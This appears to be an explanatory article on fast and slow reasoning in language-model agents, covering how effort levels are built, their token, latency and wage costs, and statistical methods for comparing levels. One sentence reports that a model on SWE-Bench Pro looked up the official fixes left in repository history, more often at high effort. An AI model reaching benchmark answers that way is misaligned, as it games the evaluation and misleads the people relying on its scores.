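# Fast and slow thinking in language-model agents: when deliberate reasoning helps and when it wastes time

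## What fast and slow thinking mean in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task or gives up. Before each action it can write anything from almost nothing to pages of reasoning, which the user may never see. Acting with little or no reasoning is called fast thinking, or fast mode, and acting after long reasoning is called slow thinking, or slow mode. With most current models, developers can pick a point between the two through an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high. More reasoning takes more time and money and often, but not always, gives a better result.

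A turn is one pass of the loop, consisting of one call to the model and the action it produces. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The trajectory is the record of all the turns on one task.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a shop's billing code. In its first turn, the agent runs the tests and sees that the code returns a total of $3.84 for three items at $1.16 each plus 10 percent tax, but the test expects $3.83. In its second turn, it opens the function that computes the total and finds that the code rounds the tax on each item before adding up. This gives 12 cents of tax per item, or 36 cents in total, while rounding once on the whole order would give 35 cents.

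On the third turn, the model in fast mode outputs little more than the edit itself, which moves the rounding to the end. The agent reruns the test, sees it pass and stops. In slow mode the model starts from the same history but first writes a few hundred words of reasoning. It notes that the test requires a single rounding, but that receipts often print tax per item, so another function may rely on the per-item figures, and it would be safer to look for one before changing anything. It then searches for such a function. If nothing else uses those figures, the reasoning and the search wasted time, and both modes end with the same small fix. If the receipt printer does use them, the fast edit has broken something that no test covers.

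(In OpenAI's *Model guidance*, "Fast mode" and "Ultrafast mode" mean something else: quicker API service for one of its models, GPT-6 Astra.)

### Reasoning tokens and where they came from

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reasoning tokens are the ones a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. OpenAI hides them from its API customers but bills them as output, and a single response can contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands. They also take up room in the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. They count toward any cap on output length, so a model with a low cap can reach it before writing any visible text, and the customer still pays.

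Recent models can reason between tool calls as well as at the start of a task, and developers have changed how much of that reasoning they keep. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, the previous version dropped its accumulated reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, and then had to reconstruct its place in the task. DeepSeek-V4 keeps all of its reasoning in conversations that use tools.

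Prompting was the first way to get models to write out their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) showed that a model given a few worked examples, with the steps included, would write out its own steps and get more problems right. Later models were trained to do this unprompted. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, says that OpenAI's o1 popularised these models and that DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published recipe called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a maths or programming problem, and a program checks the answer and gives the attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1's reward covered only the final answer and its format, yet the model learned to explain,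 backtrack and correct itself on the way to an answer.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed these problems by first training the model on written examples, and the combination became the standard way to make a reasoning model.

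### How makers build an effort setting

A model trained like this reasons at whatever length worked best in training. Developers let users control that length in several ways, and a label such as "high" doesn't show which one is used. Developers of closed models mostly keep the method secret. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), which used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, found no detailed public account of how their effort levels work.

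OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to adjust how much they reason based on a keyword in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation. The keyword can be low, medium or high, and it influences the amount of reasoning without capping it. In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, higher settings tended to produce more reasoning tokens before the answer.

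Developers can instead set a hard limit on reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen3. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software inserts a sentence to the effect that time is short and ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer from what it has. The model doesn't plan for a small budget, so it starts the same line of thought it would have started with a large one and gets cut off. ByteDance's Seed-OSS avoids some of that problem by tracking how many tokens it has used as it reasons. In a sample in *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark of ways to switch reasoning on and off, the model writes partway through its reasoning that it has used 200 tokens and has 800 left.

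A third approach penalizes tokens during training. In its simplest form, the reward is the score minus *c* × *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens and *c* is the penalty for each. If *c* = 0.00005, another thousand tokens reduce the reward by 0.05, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. With a penalty one-fifth as large, the threshold is one point. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, trained its open model Inkling by varying the penalty from sample to sample, along with a system message stating the effort level, until the model learned to match the number of tokens it used to the message. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* describes a continuous scale from 0.0 up to but not including 1.0, with a default of 0.9 and presets that include "low" at 0.3 and "medium" at 0.6. Even a setting of 0.0 only pushes the model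 toward no reasoning and does not rule it out.

DeepSeek-V4 has three modes (no thinking, high and max), and DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for them, with different length penalties and different context windows. It then merged these and its subject specialists, more than ten teachers in all, into one model by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate its teachers. The student writes its own attempts, and training minimises

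$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ for the *i*-th teacher and $w_i$ for that teacher's weight. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token lie from the teacher's. The finished model has a single set of weights that behaves like a thrifty teacher in one mode and a lavish one in another. Max mode stacks a prompt on top of the training: a paragraph at the start of the system prompt demands the "absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted".

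Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, adds token budgets that vary from problem to problem. A single limit would teach the model very little, because almost any attempt at an easy problem would fit under it and possibly no successful attempt at a hard one would. Moonshot also used specialist models. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on the technical report, there were nine, each for one combination of subject area and effort level, and a distillation step merged them.

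### Why a higher level can lose to a lower one

None of these methods trains a model to do at least as well at high effort as at low effort on each task. The token price shows how far a guarantee could go even in the ideal case. Say training finds the best possible behaviour at two prices, *p* for low effort and a smaller *q* for high effort. Write $S$ for the average score and $N$ for the average number of tokens. Each behaviour is the best at its own price, so

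$$S_{low} - pN_{low} \ge S_{high} - pN_{high}$$

$$S_{high} - qN_{high} \ge S_{low} - qN_{low}$$

Adding the two lines gives $(p - q)(N_{high} - N_{low}) \ge 0$, so the high-effort model writes at least as much as the low-effort one. The second line then implies that its average score is at least as good. This result is an average over the training problems and assumes that training found the optimum. Real training doesn't reach it, and a developer's task probably wasn't among the training problems. Thinking Machines warns its users that a larger effort value does not guarantee higher accuracy on every sample.

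Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at different effort levels on the same tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four of its attempts at five questions it had solved at low. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, losing eight and gaining five.

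The agent half of that evidence is weaker than it looks because each agent task ran only once per effort level. When Sun and colleagues examined four runs per task on another benchmark, reversals were about as common as chance would predict. So a task solved at low effort and failed at high may just be bad luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for a large fall in the average score. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data work in companies, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every step up in effort, while Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 21.1 at low, 26.3 at medium and 24.4 at high. Qwen's drop at high effort probably came from its context window, which is the shortest in the comparison and fills sooner when reasoning is longer. All 65 runs that ran out of context were Qwen's.

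Model developers' own curves of accuracy against effort tend to look smoother. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy rises steadily with effort on both reasoning and agent benchmarks. On *Argo-Bench*, the same model's score dipped from 21.6 at low effort to 20.5 at high, then rose to 25.4 at extra-high.

### The analogy with System 1 and System 2

The words "fast" and "slow" come from psychology. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised a division of human thought into System 1, which is quick and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Model makers have adopted this language. *DeepSeek-V4* describes its no-thinking mode as "fast, intuitive responses based on habits or simple rules" and its high mode as conscious logical analysis.

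The analogy is partly right about difficulty. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people with gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems that required finding the best explanation for a set of facts. The model used more reasoning tokens on problems that took people longer, though the correlation was modest (0.34 at low effort, 0.30 at high). On the third of the problems that people found hardest, the model got 69.2 percent right at high effort and 53.8 percent at low effort. High effort had no such advantage on the easiest third.

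The fast/slow analogy misleads by suggesting two systems. Usually there is one model with the same weights in both modes, and in slow mode it generates more text and then takes that text into account. Hu and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models used about as much of their network's depth per token as the base models they came from. The gain came from having more text to draw on. There is often no sharp line between the modes either. Inkling, for example, has a continuous scale. The two-system picture fits better when a developer runs a small fast model beside a large slow one.

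Kahneman's System 2 can also catch System 1's mistakes and overrule them. In slow mode, however, a model that reflects on its answer in the middle of reasoning mostly confirms what it already had, according to one analysis in the survey by Hu and colleagues. Fast turns also don't guarantee that an agent finishes quickly, because it may need more of them. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues counted an average of 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort.

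### What the newest models offer

By December 2026, model makers mostly used the same names for effort levels but had not agreed on how many there should be or where to start. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Effort*, Google Cloud, Kimi's *Reasoning Effort* and the Thinking Machines page above.

| Model | Effort levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
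| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Kimi K3 | low, high, max | max |
| Inkling | any value from 0.0 to just under 1.0 | 0.9 |

Several of the strongest models no longer let developers turn reasoning off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to none, and thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. But models can still do almost no reasoning when effort is set to low. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models answer, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 14 reasoning tokens per answer at low effort, and the reported count for Gemini 4 Argon was zero.

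The levels are guidance rather than fixed amounts of reasoning. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes its levels as relative guidelines. Anthropic's setting also affects tool use, so at lower effort Claude makes fewer tool calls and writes them more tersely. In the billing example, a lower level could therefore remove both the search for other callers and the paragraph of reasoning that led to it.

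The same level name can mean different amounts of thinking in two generations of one model. Anthropic tells developers to test their settings again on Claude Sonnet 5.5, because a given level does not produce the same amount of thinking as it did on Sonnet 5. The differences between makers are larger. In *Argo-Bench*, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treated a request for medium as high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max treated extra-high as high. Tinfoil, a company that hosts open models, instead returns an error when a request asks gpt-oss for any level other than the three it supports. A developer who compares four models at "medium" may therefore be running two of them at high.

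## What thinking costs in time and money over a whole run

An effort level applies to every turn of a run, so a few extra seconds of reasoning per turn can add up to many minutes. Effort can also change how many turns the agent takes, which affects both the run's duration and its cost.

### How long a run takes

In each turn, the user waits for the model to start writing, then for it to finish writing, then for the tool to run. Engineers call the wait before the model writes anything the time to first token. It covers the trip over the network, any queue at the provider and the time the model needs to read its input. After that, the model writes at a fairly steady number of tokens per second. Over a run of $n$ turns, the total time is

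$$T = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left( F_t + \frac{N_t}{r} + U_t \right)$$

where $F_t$ is the time to first token in turn $t$, $N_t$ is the number of tokens the model generates (reasoning included), $r$ is its speed in tokens per second and $U_t$ is the time the tool takes.

Suppose an agent takes 20 turns at 80 tokens per second. In fast mode it writes 400 reasoning tokens per turn, or 8,000 in all, which takes 100 seconds. In slow mode it writes 4,000 per turn, or 80,000 in all, which takes 1,000 seconds, almost 17 minutes. If each turn also needs 1.1 seconds before the first token and 3 seconds for the tool, both runs grow by 82 seconds. The slow run then takes 1,082 seconds, about six times as long as the fast run's 182, with ten times as many reasoning tokens.

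These speeds are realistic for a large model on a premium service. Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to model providers, gives a median of 84 tokens per second and 1.1 seconds to first token from its live traffic in *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*. Alderson (2026), in *Making agents fast*, warns that providers' speeds vary a lot with the time of day and the load, so a single timed run can mislead.

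The example also uses the same number of turns in both modes, but with real agents the number often differs. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organization, raising a model's effort multiplied its reasoning tokens per run by up to 56.9 and its turns by up to 3.8. Each added turn means another wait for the first token and another tool call.

### Why long trajectories make input expensive

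Extra turns also raise the bill, because the model remembers nothing between calls. On every turn the harness sends the whole history again: the instructions, every action so far and every tool result. If the history starts at $B$ tokens and each turn adds $a$ more, the model reads

$$nB + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in $n$ turns. With a starting history of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more per turn, that is 580,000 tokens over 20 turns and 1.96 million over 40. Twice the turns means more than three times the reading. Even in slow mode, the agent in the example writes only 80,000 tokens while it reads those 580,000.

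Providers partly offset this with prompt caching. After a model has processed a stretch of text, the provider stores the result and reuses it when the next request begins with the same text. Cached tokens cost less and shorten the time to first token. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a million input tokens cost $2 on GPT-6.1 Sol. Storing them in a 30-minute cache costs $2.50, reading them back costs $0.10, and a million output tokens cost $10.

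At those prices, the 20-turn run stores 48,000 tokens in the cache for $0.12 and reads 532,000 from it for $0.05. Input costs $0.17 in total, compared with $1.16 without a cache. Reasoning adds $0.08 in fast mode, for a total of $0.25, and $0.80 in slow mode, for a total of $0.97.

Anthropic's *Pricing* shows the same pattern. Storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2.

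Even with caching, longer runs cost more, and going from 20 turns to 40 raises the example's input bill from $0.17 to $0.41. A model that keeps its reasoning in the history, as DeepSeek-V4 does when it uses tools, also rereads that reasoning on every later turn, which would add about $0.26 to the slow run. Caches also expire. At 80 tokens per second, a model writes 24,000 tokens in five minutes, so one very long stretch of reasoning or one slow tool could outlast a five-minute cache, and the next call would then process the whole history at full price.

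Some models also cost more per token once the history gets long. OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices of any GPT-6 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens and multiplies the output price by 1.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, even if much of it comes from the cache. Anthropic's larger current models have no such surcharge.

### What higher effort costs on tasks that low effort already solves

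Sun and colleagues also measured what each effort level cost, keeping each model's prompts and harness the same. They tested eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, and the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the four benchmarks consist of single-answer questions. These were 30 competition maths problems from AIME 2026, with ten attempts at each, and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, with four attempts at each. The agent benchmarks were the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve fixing reported problems in real code repositories. The study cost about $14,000, even though the models attempted each agent task only once per effort level and the OpenAI and Anthropic models never ran at max effort.

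Sun and colleagues compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On those tasks, more effort can't add a success, so any increase in cost is waste. Average costs across all tasks would be harder to interpret, because a higher level may cost more partly by working longer on hard tasks that it goes on to solve. We can learn little from this comparison about harder tasks, where extra effort might turn a failure into a success and be well worth the cost.

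On tasks solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh effort multiplied the average cost by 2.51 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.04 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and its average trajectory grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls.

Input and output costs both contributed to that last increase. The input bill rose from $0.17 to $0.60, or 3.5 times, while the number of calls slightly less than doubled. This is roughly what resending a growing history would produce. The other $0.54 of the increase paid for generated text. Some of the extra calls were checks the agent ran on its own work. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts as a fixed multiplier on computation, and that a model at high effort does not use less when the task turns out to be easy.

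The SWE-Bench Pro numbers have two weaknesses. The repositories' history contained the official fixes, which GPT-5.6 Sol looked up far more often at high effort, and the numbers come from single runs, so some differences may reflect luck. After Sun and colleagues removed the history, the highest effort still cost more than the lowest for all eight models on the tasks solved at every effort level, by factors from 1.83 to 25.59. Published runs from another benchmark, DeepSWE, are less exposed to luck because they include four attempts at each of 113 long programming tasks. There, average cost rose with every step up in effort for all five models that Sun and colleagues could compare. From low to xhigh, it rose by a factor of 4.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.20 for Claude Sonnet 5.

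On DeepSWE's long tasks, input tokens made up 69 to 91 percent of the API bill, and reasoning tokens made up at most 15 percent. A developer who counts only the price of reasoning tokens would miss most of the cost of a higher effort level.

### Why turning reasoning off can cost more

Turning reasoning off can raise the total cost if it leads to extra turns. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna made about four times as many calls as at low effort and cost 4.58 times as much on the tasks it solved at every reasoning level. Reasoning no longer added to the cost, but the average input cost rose about twelvefold, from $0.0021 to $0.0258.

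Setting effort to none removes reasoning within a turn but doesn't limit the number of turns. Sun and colleagues say that agents compensate with longer trajectories. The model probably finds out by trial and error what it would otherwise have worked out in a paragraph of reasoning. In the billing example from the previous section, an agent without reasoning might edit the rounding, run the test, undo the edit and try another place. Every attempt and its output stay in the history, which the harness resends on each later turn.

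Luna's 16 additional calls would also take about 66 seconds, at 1.1 seconds to first token and 3 seconds for each tool. In that time, a model could write more than 5,000 reasoning tokens at 80 tokens per second.

Not every agent needs to reason at length. In *CoworkerBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort averaged 6 reasoning tokens per run and passed 55.1 percent of the time, while Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort averaged 41,299 and passed 55.3 percent of the time. A developer who can choose both the model and the effort level may get the same result faster from a stronger model that hardly reasons.

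### Putting a price on the wait

An API bill leaves out the time of the person who is waiting. Sun and colleagues add it with this formula:

$$C_{full} = C_{API} + \frac{w \, N_{out}}{3600 \, r}$$

$C_{API}$ is the provider's bill, $N_{out}$ is the number of tokens the model generates over the run, $r$ is its speed in tokens per second, and $w$ is the user's hourly wage. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For $w$, they use $33.54, the average wage across all American occupations.

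In the 20-turn example, the reasoning costs $0.93 of the user's time in fast mode and $9.32 in slow mode, while the tokens cost $0.08 and $0.80. At 80 tokens per second, waiting idle for a million tokens costs $116 of a person's time, and OpenAI charges $10 to generate them on GPT-6.1 Sol.

Sun and colleagues also found that waiting made up most of the combined cost, between 58 and 98 percent in their agent comparisons. For GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort on SWE-Bench Pro, including waiting raised the average cost of a task from $1.24 to $4.62.

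The formula underestimates the cost of the user's time because it counts only the time the model spends writing. The 82 seconds of tool calls and first-token waits in the example would add $0.76 to each run. At a higher wage of $71.20 an hour, the average for American software developers, the slow run's reasoning takes $19.78 worth of the user's time.

The formula overestimates the cost of waiting if the user does something else in the meantime. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, but they cite research showing that users of coding agents still spend time idle, and that people who switch between tasks feel more stress and do worse work afterwards. One way to test the assumption that the user loses the whole wait is to multiply the waiting term by $f$, the share the user loses. Even if $f$ is 0.1, the slow run's reasoning costs $0.93 in lost time, still more than its tokens cost. The two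 costs are equal when the user loses about five seconds of every minute of waiting.

That share probably depends on the length of the wait. A hundred seconds is too short to start on anything else, but 17 minutes is long enough to answer some email. The assumption that the user sits idle therefore fits the fast run better than the slow one, and the tenfold gap between $0.93 and $9.32 is probably too wide. If the user does other work during the slow run and then needs five minutes to get back into the problem, the wait costs $2.80, three times as much as in fast mode.

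The assumption fails for people who run several agents at once. Anthropic describes organizations in which users have multiple sessions open. If someone watches four agents for an hour, applying the formula to each agent counts that hour's wages four times. For an agent that runs overnight, the waiting term is zero, and slow mode costs only $0.72 more than fast mode in the example.

### Paying for faster serving

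Users who want the reasoning without the wait can pay the provider to run the same model faster. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell a service called Fast mode. Both advertise up to 2.5 times the output speed, OpenAI in its *Fast mode* documentation. OpenAI's Ultrafast is faster still. The prices below are per million input tokens and per million output tokens, as of December 2026.

| Model | Standard | Fast mode | Ultrafast |
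|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | $24 / $120 until 28 February 2027, then $48 / $240 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 | $12 / $60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | – |

Ultrafast was released as a limited preview in August 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertised up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, up to 14 times the standard speed. Those figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. At that speed, the slow run's reasoning would take 25 minutes. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast is up to 8 times as fast as standard, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026).

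All of these speeds are quoted as "up to" figures. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI commits to running GPT-5.6 Sol at more than 80 tokens per second 99 percent of the time. It makes no such commitment for its GPT-6 models.

The next table applies GPT-6.1 Sol's prices to the 20-turn example. It assumes that the faster services reach their full advertised speed, and it values the user's time at $33.54 an hour for the whole run, including tool time and first-token waits.

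| Reasoning tokens per turn | Service | Time | API bill | User's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Standard | 1,082 s | $0.97 | $10.08 | $11.05 |
| 4,000 | Fast mode | 482 s | $1.95 | $4.49 | $6.44 |
| 4,000 | Ultrafast | 207 s | $5.84 | $1.93 | $7.77 |
| 400 | Standard | 182 s | $0.25 | $1.70 | $1.95 |

Doubling the token price to get the answer in less than half the time is a good deal for a user who waits the whole time, and for anyone who loses more than about 17 percent of the wait. Ultrafast is a better deal than Fast mode only if the user's time is worth more than about $51 an hour.

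Using less reasoning on the standard service is by far the cheapest option, provided the result is just as good. A model at maximum effort on a fast service is much slower than one at low or medium effort on a slow service, which Alderson admits to constantly overlooking when comparing providers' speeds.

Faster serving also helps less when agents take many short turns. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, the gain is mostly in output tokens per second, not time to first token. Tools run no faster either. In the example, generating output 2.5 times as fast makes the slow run 2.2 times as fast overall, but the fast run only 1.5 times as fast. In Alderson's illustration, the model accounts for 24 seconds of a 60-second task, so doubling its speed cuts the task to 48 seconds. Speeding up the tools may help such agents more. Alderson has seen a single command start hundreds of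 thousands of processes, and shells that took longer to start than the commands they ran.

Users can also accept slower service for a lower price. For four of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI takes 30 percent off eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40 percent off those with an eight-hour window. These discounts suit single requests better than agents, because an agent has to finish one turn before it can begin the next. In the worst case, 20 turns with a two-hour window would take 40 hours.

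Changing speed partway through a run costs extra. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Fast mode and standard speed keep separate caches, so the first time a user turns on Fast mode in a conversation, the model rereads the entire history at the full Fast mode input price. On Opus 5.5, that is $1.60 for a history of 200,000 tokens. Later switches also make the model reread some or all of the history uncached. Anthropic therefore recommends choosing the speed at the start of a session.

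## How to test whether more thinking helped

A developer who sets an agent to xhigh effort and gets a working fix can't tell whether low effort would have produced it too. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge how much of it they needed even after seeing the result. After a car repair, for example, the owner knows that the car runs but not whether it needed a new part or a tighter bolt. Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is a credence good because a successful run doesn't show that the effort was necessary, and rerunning the task at another level to check is rarely worth the cost.

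API customers pay for reasoning tokens that they often can't read, which makes it harder to tell whether more thinking helped. Sun and colleagues want providers to make these charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls. That would solve only part of the problem, since a model may really have written the 40,000 tokens on the bill for a task that needed 400. Developers with many similar tasks can learn more by running them at two effort levels and comparing the results.

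### Changing only the effort level

A test of two effort levels needs the same tasks, prompts, harness and model for both. If anything else changes along with the effort level, the developer can't tell which change made the difference. *CoworkerBench* has this problem in its test of Devin, a commercial agent from the company Cognition. Devin used Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort and solved 35.0 percent of the tasks in a single run. In the benchmark's own harness, the same model solved 20.2 percent at low effort and 47.0 percent at max. *CoworkerBench* did not run its own harness at high effort, so its results can't show whether Devin's score came from its effort level or from its prompts and tools.

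The tasks should resemble the agent's real work, but a developer shouldn't pick them from past failures. Suppose the developer collects 40 tasks that the agent failed at medium effort, and the agent's true chance of solving each one is 40 percent. If high effort is no better than medium, a rerun at either level will still solve about 16 of them.

The model may also change during the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice and keep the same name. If all the low-effort runs happen this week and all the high-effort runs next month, the comparison may be between two different models. Alternating between the two effort levels avoids this.

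Developers should also check that the effort setting changed how much the model reasoned. *TaxoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well research agents find and organise papers, tested each model at its lowest and highest effort and recorded its reasoning tokens. The count for Claude Sonnet 5 was zero at both settings, so the paper warns readers not to treat that pair of results as evidence about reasoning.

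Each run's record should include its success or failure, its input, output and reasoning tokens, its number of turns and its wall-clock time. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded eight outcomes for each run of two coding agents, including cost, time and the length of the submitted script. Runs that used more tokens reliably produced longer scripts, but not reliably better scores. A developer who recorded only the amount of work would have thought the extra effort was helping.

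To measure how long a user would wait, a developer can time agents with a real clock, running as many at once as they expect in practice. Kapoor and colleagues ran their agents on hundreds of machines at once and warn that rate limits may have distorted their timings. In *CoworkerBench*, each turn takes 30 simulated seconds no matter how long the model reasons, so an agent can't miss a deadline by thinking too long within a turn.

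### Why totals mislead

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, which seems to favour high effort slightly. Grouping the tasks by whether the model solved them at both levels, only one, or neither is more informative.

| | Solved at xhigh | Failed at xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved at high** | 68 | 8 |
| **Failed at high** | 5 | 8 |

On 76 tasks, the result was the same at both levels, so those tasks can't show which level is better. All the evidence is in the 13 tasks whose result changed, consisting of five gains and eight regressions. If the two levels were equally good, each changed task would be as likely to be a gain as a regression, like a coin toss. The sign test calculates how often 13 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as eight to five:

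$$p = 2 \times \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{13}{i}}{2^{13}} = 2 \times \frac{2380}{8192} \approx 0.58$$

A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 58 percent of the time, so one run per level isn't enough to tell high and xhigh apart or to show that they are equally good. With 13 changed tasks, the split would have to be at least 11 to 2 to reach the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05.

The same difference in totals can be strong or weak evidence. Suppose xhigh had solved 83 tasks, seven more than high. If it had gained seven and lost none, *p* would be 0.016. If it had gained ten and lost three, *p* would be 0.09, and some users would see the agent fail tasks it used to solve.

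Checking whether error bars overlap is a poor substitute for comparing the two effort levels task by task. Sun and colleagues give 95 percent intervals of 77 to 91 percent for high effort and 73 to 89 percent for xhigh. Each interval includes uncertainty from how hard the 89 tasks happen to be, which cancels out in a task-by-task comparison because the tasks are the same for both levels.

### Why one run per task is not enough

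The 13 changes may have nothing to do with effort. In *CoworkerBench*, each model attempted every task three times at the same setting. For GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort, two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 23 percent of the time. Across all 20 combinations of model and effort level, this rate ranged from 13 to 31 percent. The 13 changed tasks on Terminal-Bench are 15 percent of the total, near the bottom of that range. The benchmarks are very different, but a second run of GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort could plausibly have changed as many results.

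Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies between repeated runs. They ran twelve configurations ten times each on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to make the model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation.

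A small difference between runs can grow. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B began two runs of a task in the web framework Django with the same 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it went to a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a directory, read more of the code and solved the task. The three models in this study are weaker than the best current ones, but the *CoworkerBench* results show that current models also vary a lot between runs.

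The number of runs a developer needs depends on the size of the effect. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total score from run to run and $\delta$ is the difference to detect, the number of runs per level is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Bjarnason and colleagues found that benchmark scores typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run. With that much variation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two thinking levels at *p* < 0.05 requires two runs of the whole benchmark per level if the difference is five points, nine if it is two points and 36 if it is one point.

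Those numbers are for 500 tasks, and most developers have far fewer. With 50 equally unpredictable tasks, $\sigma$ rises to about 4.7 points. Detecting a five-point difference then takes 15 runs per level, and detecting a ten-point difference takes four. A small private test can show that a level is much better or much worse, but it will miss most modest gains.

Scores on long, open-ended tasks can vary even more from run to run. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of particle-physics data analysis, ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times at each of four effort levels on one task. At medium, the default, the three scores ranged from 8 to 89 percent of an expert's. Three runs were too few to separate the averages at medium, high and max (36, 49 and 38 percent), although max cost about twice as much as medium. Only low effort stood out, with all three runs scoring 11 percent or less.

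A developer who runs each task several times can compare the number of successes instead of a single pass or fail. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for this. The test ranks the changes in each task's number of successes by size, then compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. It can therefore detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two in three, which a count of solved tasks would miss.

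Sun and colleagues also looked for regressions in the DeepSWE runs, counting a task as solved if any of its four runs at an effort level passed. Even so, every model lost at least one task at each step up in effort. Between high and xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12, so its total fell from 90 to 85 of 113. A sign test on those 19 tasks gives a *p* of 0.36, which fits the earlier conclusion that regressions were about as common as chance would predict.

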